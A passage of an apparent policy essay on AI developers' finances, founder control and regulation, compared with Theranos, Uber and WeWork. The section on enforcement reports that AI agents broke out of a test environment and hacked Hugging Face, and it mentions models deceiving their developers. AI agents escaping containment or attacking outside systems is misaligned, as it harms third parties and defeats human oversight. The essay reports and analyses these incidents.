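Training is also the work that a safety pause would interrupt. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that at least two thirds of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it could supply, so during a pause it could earn money by moving some chips from training to serving customers. It could also use some for safety research.

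In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) see the commitments as part of a system in which nobody can refuse. They write that the capital behind AI developers "bets on speed" and prevents the companies from slowing down. They are right about the direction of the pressure, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that they overstate its strength. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and in November it received about $118 billion more, before fees, from the listing and the sale to technology companies. The total, about $249 billion, was more than three times the compute and infrastructure bills due over the following year.

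Anthropic's bills will rise, and Tom's Hardware estimated that its five largest compute contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, it would fall about $35 billion a year short of the contracts' cost, before Anthropic paid its staff and sales partners, and $249 billion would cover that gap for seven years. If Anthropic also lost half its revenue, the money would last between three and four years. These are crude estimates, and lenders and shareholders would object long before the money ran out. Even so, a pause of a few months would not threaten Anthropic's survival, although several years without growth might.

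OpenAI has much less financial room. It has signed up for about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade and had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Spread evenly from 2027 to 2030, the payments would come to nearly $190 billion a year. Its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. Unless its revenue grows several times over or its suppliers agree to change the contracts, OpenAI will need new investors again soon. The suppliers might agree, since a bankrupt OpenAI would be no use to them. Even so, OpenAI is close to the position of a startup that has to impress its next investors before its money runs out.

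### Uber and WeWork at their peaks

SoftBank, which has committed $30 billion to OpenAI, was also the main backer of WeWork, which rented offices on long leases and sublet them on short ones. In January 2019, SoftBank's investment valued WeWork at $47 billion. Uber was worth about $82 billion when it went public that May.

| | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
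| WeWork, January 2019 | $47 billion | $1.8 billion (2018) | 26 |
| Uber, May 2019 | $82 billion | $11.3 billion (2018) | 7 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion (annualized) | 25 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion (third quarter times four) | 22 |

The comparison makes the AI developers look better because it uses their current pace of sales but the previous year's revenue for Uber and WeWork. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was about $35 billion, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, so its valuation was 43 times revenue on that basis. But Anthropic was also growing much faster than Uber or WeWork. Its revenue rose 47% in one quarter, about as much as Uber's rose in all of 2018.

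The contracts look even more similar. WeWork's 2019 prospectus listed $47.2 billion of future lease payments, 26 times the company's revenue for the previous year. Anthropic's $895 billion is also about 26 times its revenue for the previous 12 months. Both companies had promised to pay suppliers for many years, while their customers could leave at short notice. WeWork cancelled its listing in September 2019, when investors objected to the price, and needed a rescue from SoftBank the next month.

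The companies differ in what they did with their money. WeWork's loss in 2018 was about as large as its revenue, and it was running out of cash. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion of it, Zvi found. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that used no cash. Anthropic had sold notes that investors could turn into shares, and when the company became more valuable, it had to record the increase in the notes' value as a cost. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in those six months.

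Uber sold rides for less than they cost to provide. Anthropic, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware, kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running its models for customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. That estimate weakens O'Reilly's suspicion in 2024 that Anthropic, like Uber, might satisfy its investors only by crushing its competitors. But those margins leave out the cost of training the next model, and Anthropic cannot stop training new models for long if customers choose whichever model is best. OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic on less revenue, so the comparison with Uber fits OpenAI better.

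### Does a stock listing add pressure?

Anthropic's share price now updates every few seconds. The shares traded as high as $115.10 on the first day, fell to $73.85 within a week and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Most employees own shares, and some could sell up to 10% of them from the first day. The people who would have to argue for delaying a model can now see every day what investors think of the company's progress. Analysts will compare each quarter's revenue with their forecasts, and shares usually fall when a company misses them.

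The plan Anthropic presented to its new investors also depends on speed. Zvi reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement, or using AI systems to build better ones, central to the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the filing understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Investors who accepted that plan will expect Anthropic to carry it out.

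But public shareholders have less power over Anthropic than a venture investor has over a startup. A venture investor can refuse to fund the next round. A public shareholder who dislikes Anthropic's decisions can sell, but Anthropic keeps the money it raised. Public shareholders also cannot outvote the co-founders, who hold just over half the votes on most matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can defend a costly safety decision as part of its stated purpose. Axios warned before the listing that this status could lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

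O'Reilly saw public scrutiny as another advantage of public markets, and complained that private funding let founders and employees sell some of their shares without it. In its IPO filing, Anthropic had to disclose contracts, losses and more than 90 pages of risks, including that its models might act in harmful ways nobody had asked for. Theranos's investors never received a comparable disclosure. The risks listed in CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* included the company's conflict with the Trump administration and the possibility that demand would fall short of the computing power Anthropic had bought.

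The one early test came days after the listing, when Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen security and alignment. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) classed the news as neutral for the shares, which went on to reach their record that same week. The rise shows that a short delay need not cause a sell-off, but it doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, because other AI shares were recovering at the time and fund managers expected Anthropic to join major stock indexes.

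This independence lasts only until the cash runs out. If Anthropic has to sell more shares to pay the bills due after 2030, its share price will matter again, and a long pause could make raising that money much more expensive. OpenAI does not yet have this independence. It wants to list in 2027, and until then it depends on private investors who, according to the Wall Street Journal, have grown more worried about its finances.

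## Does founder control weaken safety or protect it?

Founder control means that a company's founders hold enough votes or board seats that investors cannot overrule or remove them. Holmes had it at Theranos. Anthropic's seven co-founders have it too, and the company told investors that they were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This control lets founders refuse investors who want either more speed or more care. The largest body of evidence on how founders use this control concerns fraud.

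### Fraud and founder-run boards

Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Venture Fraud*, compiled a list of American venture-backed startups accused of fraud between 2000 and 2023. They searched announcements by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Justice, shareholder class actions, the Westlaw database of court records, and news reports. They matched the names, by software and by hand, to PitchBook, a commercial database of startups and their investors. This produced 2,305 companies. They removed those based abroad, those founded before 2000 and those whose alleged fraud began after they went public, which left 614. A later revision raised the total to 654. The revision's abstract describes the same patterns but omits the percentages, which come from the February version with 614 startups.

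The sample includes only cases with a claim that the founder or the company had misrepresented something important, such as its finances, technology or customers. Theranos is in the sample, but a crash like the one in Tempe would not qualify. Regulators, prosecutors or private plaintiffs had pursued 512 of the 614 cases without a dismissal. In the other 102, a court had dismissed the suit, the plaintiff had withdrawn it, or the only record was a news report.

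The researchers then followed 78,852 venture-backed startups year by year, noting when a fraud began and who controlled the board. They called a board founder-controlled if founders and other executives held more than half the seats, or exactly half while investors held fewer. Startups with such boards were 88% more likely to begin a fraud than startups whose investors controlled the board or shared control. The comparison is between startups in the same industry and year, adjusted for age, board size, valuation and the amount raised. Fraud was still rare, beginning at about one startup in 1,500 each year, so a rate 88% above the average would be about one in 800.

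Dyck and colleagues also compared each startup with itself, because dishonest founders might be more likely to insist on controlling their boards. A startup's board changes as the company raises money, so founders may control the board in some years but not in others. Frauds were still more likely to begin in the years when founders had control, which a founder's fixed character cannot explain. But the researchers describe the link only as a correlation. A founder whose sales are collapsing might start lying and fight for board seats in the same year.

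Supervision also seems to weaken when many investors share the job. Starting from the average of about four investors, each additional one was associated with an 8.4% higher rate of fraud, as was a rise of ten percentage points in the share of investors that were not independent venture firms, such as individuals, corporations, mutual funds, hedge funds and sovereign funds. In a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), the researchers write that monitoring becomes "everyone's job and no one's job". This result is less secure than the one about boards, at least when each startup is compared with itself. Startups gain investors as they age, and the researchers stop following a fraudulent startup in the year its fraud begins. Its last year in the data would therefore tend to have the most investors even if the number of investors had no effect on fraud. The researchers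 adjust for age, but this probably removes only part of the problem.

Investors competing for startups tend to vet them less and concede more to them. Dyck and colleagues measured how hot an industry's market was by its startups' valuations relative to the money they raised. A startup that raised its first venture round in a market one standard deviation hotter than average was 27% more likely to commit fraud later. Davis, in *VC-Backed Startups Commit More Fraud, and Researchers Think They Know Why*, gives 19% for the revised version. To separate the effect of surplus money from that of the industry's promise, the researchers also looked only at the part of the boom that followed money flowing into buyout funds, which buy established companies. The February estimate then rose to 139%.

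AI developers have raised money from many investors in a very hot market. But the average startup in the study was valued at $23 million, so the estimates are weak evidence about companies worth a trillion dollars.

The closest comparison in the study is a smaller group of venture-backed companies that had just gone public. Those with founder-controlled boards were 42% more likely to face a class action over fraud within two years. Those that listed with two classes of shares, which usually gives founders extra votes, were 80% more likely. The 80% figure matters more here because the founders of AI developers tend to hold power through votes rather than board seats. Zuckerberg, for example, holds only one of more than a dozen board seats at Meta. Theranos might not have counted as founder-controlled by its board seats, because most of its directors were outsiders, but Holmes could outvote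 everybody.

### From fraud to safety

The study counts accusations of fraud, but a company can take serious risks with other people's safety without lying to anyone. Investors were victims in 89% of the SEC's cases and 69% of the Justice Department's, while the public were victims in 6.5% and 22%. A venture capitalist on the board loses money when a founder invents sales figures, so has good reason to stop it. The same investor may gain when a founder skips a test that protects bystanders, for the reasons in the 20-company example. Investors who control a board could therefore reduce fraud while making the company more dangerous.

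The evidence applies best when a founder hides dangers from the board. At Theranos, a board with the power to demand quality-control records for the Edison, the company's blood-testing device, might have protected both investors and patients. If the directors know about a danger and accept it, replacing the founder's allies on the board with investors may change nothing.

Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of fraud, because large, visible companies attract more of them and some of the accused did nothing wrong. Dyck and colleagues found similar results after dropping the dismissed cases and the news reports, and the newly public companies all faced similar scrutiny. No comparable study counts skipped safety checks, which rarely leave a court record unless somebody gets hurt.

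### Kalanick's resignation

Investors can sometimes remove a founder whom they cannot outvote. In early 2017 Kalanick and two allies, his co-founder Garrett Camp and the early executive Ryan Graves, held most of Uber's votes. Kalanick had also won the right the year before to fill three extra board seats. Then in February a former engineer, Susan Fowler, described how Uber had ignored her complaints of sexual harassment, and Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber over stolen trade secrets. In March the New York Times revealed that Uber had used software called Greyball to hide its drivers from city inspectors.

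On 20 June, two partners from Benchmark met Kalanick in Chicago and handed him a letter from five investors who together held about 40% of the votes. The investors demanded that he resign immediately, and asked for independent directors and an experienced finance chief. They could not legally force him out. But Uber had lost $2.8 billion the year before and would need more money, which would have been harder to raise during a public fight with its largest backers. Kalanick resigned the same day.

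Kalanick kept his seat on Uber's board. In September 2017 he used his right to appoint two more directors without consulting the other directors, although Benchmark had sued to take that right away. The dispute ended in January 2018, when SoftBank bought a large stake and Uber abolished its high-vote shares as part of the deal.

The investors' intervention did not make Uber's test cars safer. They acted when scandals threatened the value of their shares, and their demands concerned leadership and finances. Uber cut the crew of its test cars to one person that autumn, under Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi.

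Uber's investors had leverage over Kalanick largely because the company needed cash. OpenAI has a similar need, so its investors could probably put similar pressure on Altman. Investors in Anthropic, Meta and Google have much less leverage, because those companies depend less on new money.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders tried to keep investors from controlling the company. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and when it created a profit-making arm in 2019, the nonprofit's directors stayed in charge of both. The directors had no legal duty to increase shareholders' profits, and Altman had helped design the arrangement, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

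On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them but giving no examples. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new research laboratory and told OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for them too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted to fire Altman. Many signatories also had money at stake, since they held shares and OpenAI was preparing a sale that would let them cash some in. Altman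 returned five days after his dismissal. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who had fired him, lost their seats.

It is unclear whether the directors were trying to prevent a danger. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing, and the summary OpenAI published in March 2024 attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner gave a different account that May, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and that the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. If she is right, the directors could not supervise safety because they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, much as Holmes's directors could not rely on her.

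The board was defeated even though it had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman. Microsoft had no board seat or vote, but it could hire the whole staff and already had the chips they needed. Once employees could continue the same work there, the board risked being left in charge of a company with no staff. The directors might have kept more support by explaining their reasons and showing some evidence, because employees who knew only that their chief executive was gone had little reason to side with the people who removed him.

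Uber's investors removed a founder who held a majority of the votes. OpenAI's directors had full authority to remove a chief executive who had no controlling votes, but they could not do it. In both cases, the outcome depended heavily on who could withdraw money or staff the company needed.

### Who can overrule whom

In December 2026 the five developers divide formal power as follows.

| Developer | Who holds most of the votes | Who chooses the directors |
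|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% on most matters | An independent trust picks four of seven, and the co-founders' votes decide the rest |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls board elections | The foundation |
| xAI, through SpaceX | Elon Musk | Musk |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% | Zuckerberg |
| Google, through Alphabet | Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half | Page and Brin |

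Google is unusual because its controlling founders, Page and Brin, do not run it. They could replace the board that employs the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling founder is also the chief executive, so no internal body can dismiss him without his consent.

Anthropic divides power between its co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it can elect and remove a majority of the directors, who can dismiss him. The co-founders hold a single special share through a company called Founder LLC. Each has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide. Issuing more shares does not reduce their 50.1% of voting rights, according to the prospectus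 cited in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

The arrangement can last a long time. It begins to end only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, and a 450-day transition follows, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If three founders stay, two of them can still direct a majority of the votes.

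The co-founders together own roughly 9% of the company, worth about $141 billion at the offer price, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Economists worry when insiders have many votes and few shares, because they bear little of the loss from their bad decisions. Here a small stake may also reduce the temptation to rush a launch, since less of the profit would go to the founders, though each still plans to keep shares worth about $4 billion.

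Anthropic's trust is well protected against public investors but less protected against the company's own people. Zvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. Employees other than the founders receive special shares that vote on a few matters, roughly in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. If Zvi is right, Anthropic's executives and staff could defeat the trust by voting, without threatening to leave as OpenAI's did when they defeated its directors. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

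Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its two members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee that nominates directors.

During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that a similar crisis could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, disagreed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trust chose only one of five directors at the time, but now it chooses a majority. This makes the directors more able to start such a confrontation, but they have no obvious way to keep staff from leaving if one begins.

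OpenAI reorganized in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of the shares while Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release.

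On paper, these powers are stronger than the ones the old board used against Altman, because they cover individual releases as well as the chief executive's job. However, when the reorganization took effect, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. The directors would therefore mostly be checking their own decisions. Altman has no controlling votes, but he has some of a controlling founder's security because the events of 2023 would make any director think hard before voting to remove him.

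### The cautious founder and the careless one

Suppose a founder wants to delay a model for six months because of alarming test results, but shareholders want to release it. At an ordinary company, investors could vote in directors who would release the model. A founder with control can wait. Anthropic told investors that its structure could lead to decisions against their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. Control would protect decisions like Amodei's delay in training the next model, although no public shareholder is known to have opposed the delay.

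Founder control doesn't stop customers from leaving during a safety delay, and suppliers still expect payment. For control to protect safety, a cautious founder also has to remain cautious. Anthropic's arrangement could outlast several of the people whose judgement is supposed to justify it, and years of competition could change the judgement of those who remain.

The case against founder control rests on founders who wanted less caution than their shareholders did. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the issue at annual meetings. Zuckerberg could defeat any such proposal with his own votes. It is unclear whether Meta would have acted sooner if he had held fewer votes, since other shareholders also profited from young users.

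Even so, the case weakens the assumption that investors always favour speed. A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every large company would lose heavily if an AI system damaged the wider economy. As AI developers list their shares, more of their owners will be investors like this, but at Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet they cannot outvote the founders.

Employees could provide another check, but they often admire the founder. *A fish rots from the head down* (University of St.Gallen, 2026) describes research on startups where concentrated founder influence and staff loyalty allowed fraud to persist.

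### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from a disagreement. If Anthropic's large shareholders demanded a release and the founders refused despite serious consequences, founder control would have protected safety in at least one case. If the trust's directors wanted to stop a release and the founders organized a vote to overrule them, founder control would have weakened it. A delay that everybody accepts, like Amodei's, does not show which effect founder control has.

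The effect of founder control may also depend on who tells the directors about danger. If the head of safety reports test results straight to the board, and the chief executive cannot edit the results or fire the head of safety unilaterally, the directors could notice a careless founder in time to act. If the chief executive controls the reports, even directors with strong legal powers may not know when to use them, which Toner says happened at OpenAI.

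A trust that has rejected a founder's preferred director, or a safety committee that has postponed a launch against the chief executive's wishes, has shown some independence. A body that has never refused anything might be overseeing a very careful company, or it might be approving whatever it receives. Outsiders would need to see the proposals it considered to tell which.

Five developers are too few for a statistical comparison like the one Dyck and colleagues made. Researchers could instead study industries where mistakes injure the public and regulators keep records, such as cars, medicines and aviation. They could test whether companies whose founders hold extra votes have more recalls and safety violations than similar companies whose shareholders can replace the board. They would need to count voluntary recalls made before anyone gets hurt separately, because those are evidence of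 caution.

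## Are regulators as far behind as they were with earlier startups?

Regulators know less about frontier AI than they knew about blood tests and cars, but lawmakers have acted earlier. California and the European Union adopted rules for the most capable models before any model had caused a disaster. However, Theranos and Uber also faced rules, and each found a way around them.

### The rules Theranos and Uber faced

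A company that sells a blood-testing machine to other laboratories usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the machine works before selling it. The FDA had the same authority over tests that a single laboratory developed and ran itself, but for decades generally chose not to use it. This policy suited hospital laboratories that made small numbers of tests for their own patients. Theranos kept its Edison machine in its own laboratories, so it could sell tests in pharmacies without first proving to the FDA that they worked.

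CMS still had authority over Theranos's laboratories. Its inspectors typically visit every two years and check staff, equipment and quality control, but they do not approve each test before it goes on sale. They found the problems in Newark about two years after Theranos began testing Walgreens customers. The FDA adopted a rule in 2024 to phase out its lenient policy, but a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, so the gap in oversight remained almost a decade after the scandal.

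Uber ran into a stricter regulator in California. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the $150 permit needed to test automated cars in the state. Twenty other companies had the permit, which required them to report crashes and any time a human had to take over. Uber argued that its cars were not autonomous because a person sat behind the wheel. A week later California's motor vehicle department revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, and Uber sent them to Arizona the next day. Arizona required neither a special permit nor reports of crashes and takeovers, and its governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the cars and criticized California's regulation. Fifteen months later, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Herzberg.

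Theranos used a regulatory gap between two agencies, and Uber used one between two states. Officials had relevant expertise in both cases. The FDA had reviewed blood tests for decades, and California had already written rules for testing automated cars.

### Changing the law as a business plan

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses its title term for starting a business whose plan relies heavily on getting the law changed. Uber's taxi business qualifies because most cities required taxis to have licences that its drivers did not have. Carmakers that lobby against fuel-efficiency standards are not regulatory entrepreneurs, because their business is already legal.

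The strategy usually begins with a company operating in a legal grey area or breaking the law. The company then grows as quickly as possible, so that by the time regulators respond, a ban would anger many customers. If officials try to ban it anyway, the company asks its users to put pressure on them. Unlike traditional lobbyists, who prefer quiet meetings, these companies want as much public attention as they can get.

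In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting Uber's growth. Uber offered free rides to people who would protest at City Hall, and its supporters sent City Hall more than 20,000 emails in five days. Uber also added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed a 25-minute wait and led users to a petition. The city dropped the plan. The strategy doesn't always work. Backers of a 2015 campaign in Ohio spent over $20 million on a measure that would have legalized marijuana and given them the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use, but lost.

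Some of the rules these companies fought were bad. New York had issued so few taxi licences that their price became exorbitant, and riders benefited when Uber broke that system. But a company used to treating rules as obstacles may treat a safety rule the same way, as Uber did with California's $150 permit.

Theranos also lobbied successfully for a 2015 Arizona law that let people order blood tests without a doctor. That same year, Holmes publicly supported the FDA's proposal to start regulating tests like hers. Her support made Theranos look confident in its product, although its Edison device was failing quality checks. This is a reason not to read too much into an AI developer's request for rules.

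### The laws that now apply

Four laws deal specifically with frontier AI developers.

| Law | Timing | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Document the model; for the most capable models, also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers |
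| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Publish safety information, report incidents and undergo outside audits |

The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Anthropic, 3% of revenue over the 12 months to September would be about $1 billion.

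California's law applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Larger developers must publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law focuses on catastrophes, such as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace.

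New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the New York and Illinois laws with California's because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Another California measure, SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have state-approved private organizations certify developers that volunteered.

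Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to get permission before training a model. Uber needed a permit to test one car in San Francisco, but an AI developer there needs no permit to test a system that can break into other companies' computers.

### The first enforcement

Regulators had their first serious case in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the two models involved had not been released to the public. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents.

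The case exposed a weakness in the EU's rules similar to the one Theranos used. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. If the lawyers are right, a developer could run its most dangerous systems in-house for months with little European supervision, much as Theranos kept its machine inside its own laboratories. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the Commission's plans, who said it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

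The Commission has moved slowly so far. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and whether any had happened in Europe. Bloomberg reported in December that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January.

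California moved faster by using older laws. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. He sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He blamed a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major developer had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has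 yet ruled on the allegations.

General laws make the gap narrower than the number of AI laws suggests, but SB 53 may not fit an incident like this one well. Its definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so a hack that injures nobody could fall outside it. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for such behaviour during training and testing.

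### A president against regulation

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety, and the Trump administration has spent more effort on limiting state laws than on writing a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

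On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, whereas California can fine companies that violate SB 53, though the fines are small.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sought comments in July on a proposed statement that federal rules could override conflicting state AI laws. But on 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation could matter more than the accord, because the FTC can demand documents and take companies to court.

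The strongest bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The original version would have barred states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand.

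Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trump can still veto any bill she gets through Congress. The Associated Press reported that he has dismissed talk of AI endangering humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times).

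### Asking for rules and fighting them

Uber operated in places where its service was illegal and used software to hide from inspectors. Frontier AI developers usually work in areas that no law covers yet, so they have fewer laws to break. They try to influence the rules while lawmakers are still writing them, though they disagree about what those rules should be.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a tougher California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, but in August 2026 it called SB 53 an "important foundation" and wanted it strengthened. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called the change "a surprising 180". The change came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's proposed amendment would also bind its competitors.

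Other companies have fought rules directly. xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act, as did the Justice Department, and the state replaced the law before a court ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). SB 53 also became weaker after technology companies lobbied against parts of it (Winshell, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, 2025). In Connecticut, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta asked the governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

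The industry also spends heavily on elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state-by-state regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta has created its own political groups to support state politicians friendly to the industry.

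AI developers are using a less public version of the strategy Barry and Pollman described. Uber needed its riders' support because it was fighting existing laws, and a city could have shut it down. AI developers benefit from the absence of a law, so they can succeed just by delaying one. Donations and lobbyists suit that purpose better than asking users to contact officials through an app.

In a few cases, AI developers did behave like Uber. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated copies of their books. xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data centre without air-pollution permits, maintaining that temporary turbines did not need them, while environmental groups said it was breaking the law. Both companies went ahead while the law was in dispute because waiting would have slowed them down.

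Some critics also distrust the requests for regulation. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the largest developers were using safety to keep out smaller competitors. SB 53 is poor evidence for this, since its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the federal government's AI testing centre, said the companies were planning to set their own audit rules and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more supervision by the agency equipped to do it.

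### What officials can find out

When CMS inspected Theranos's laboratory, it could check the staff and the quality-control records against written standards. Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, says no such standards exist for testing the safety of AI systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by experts who advised Newsom, also found that the science of AI evaluation was immature and that developers kept important information to themselves.

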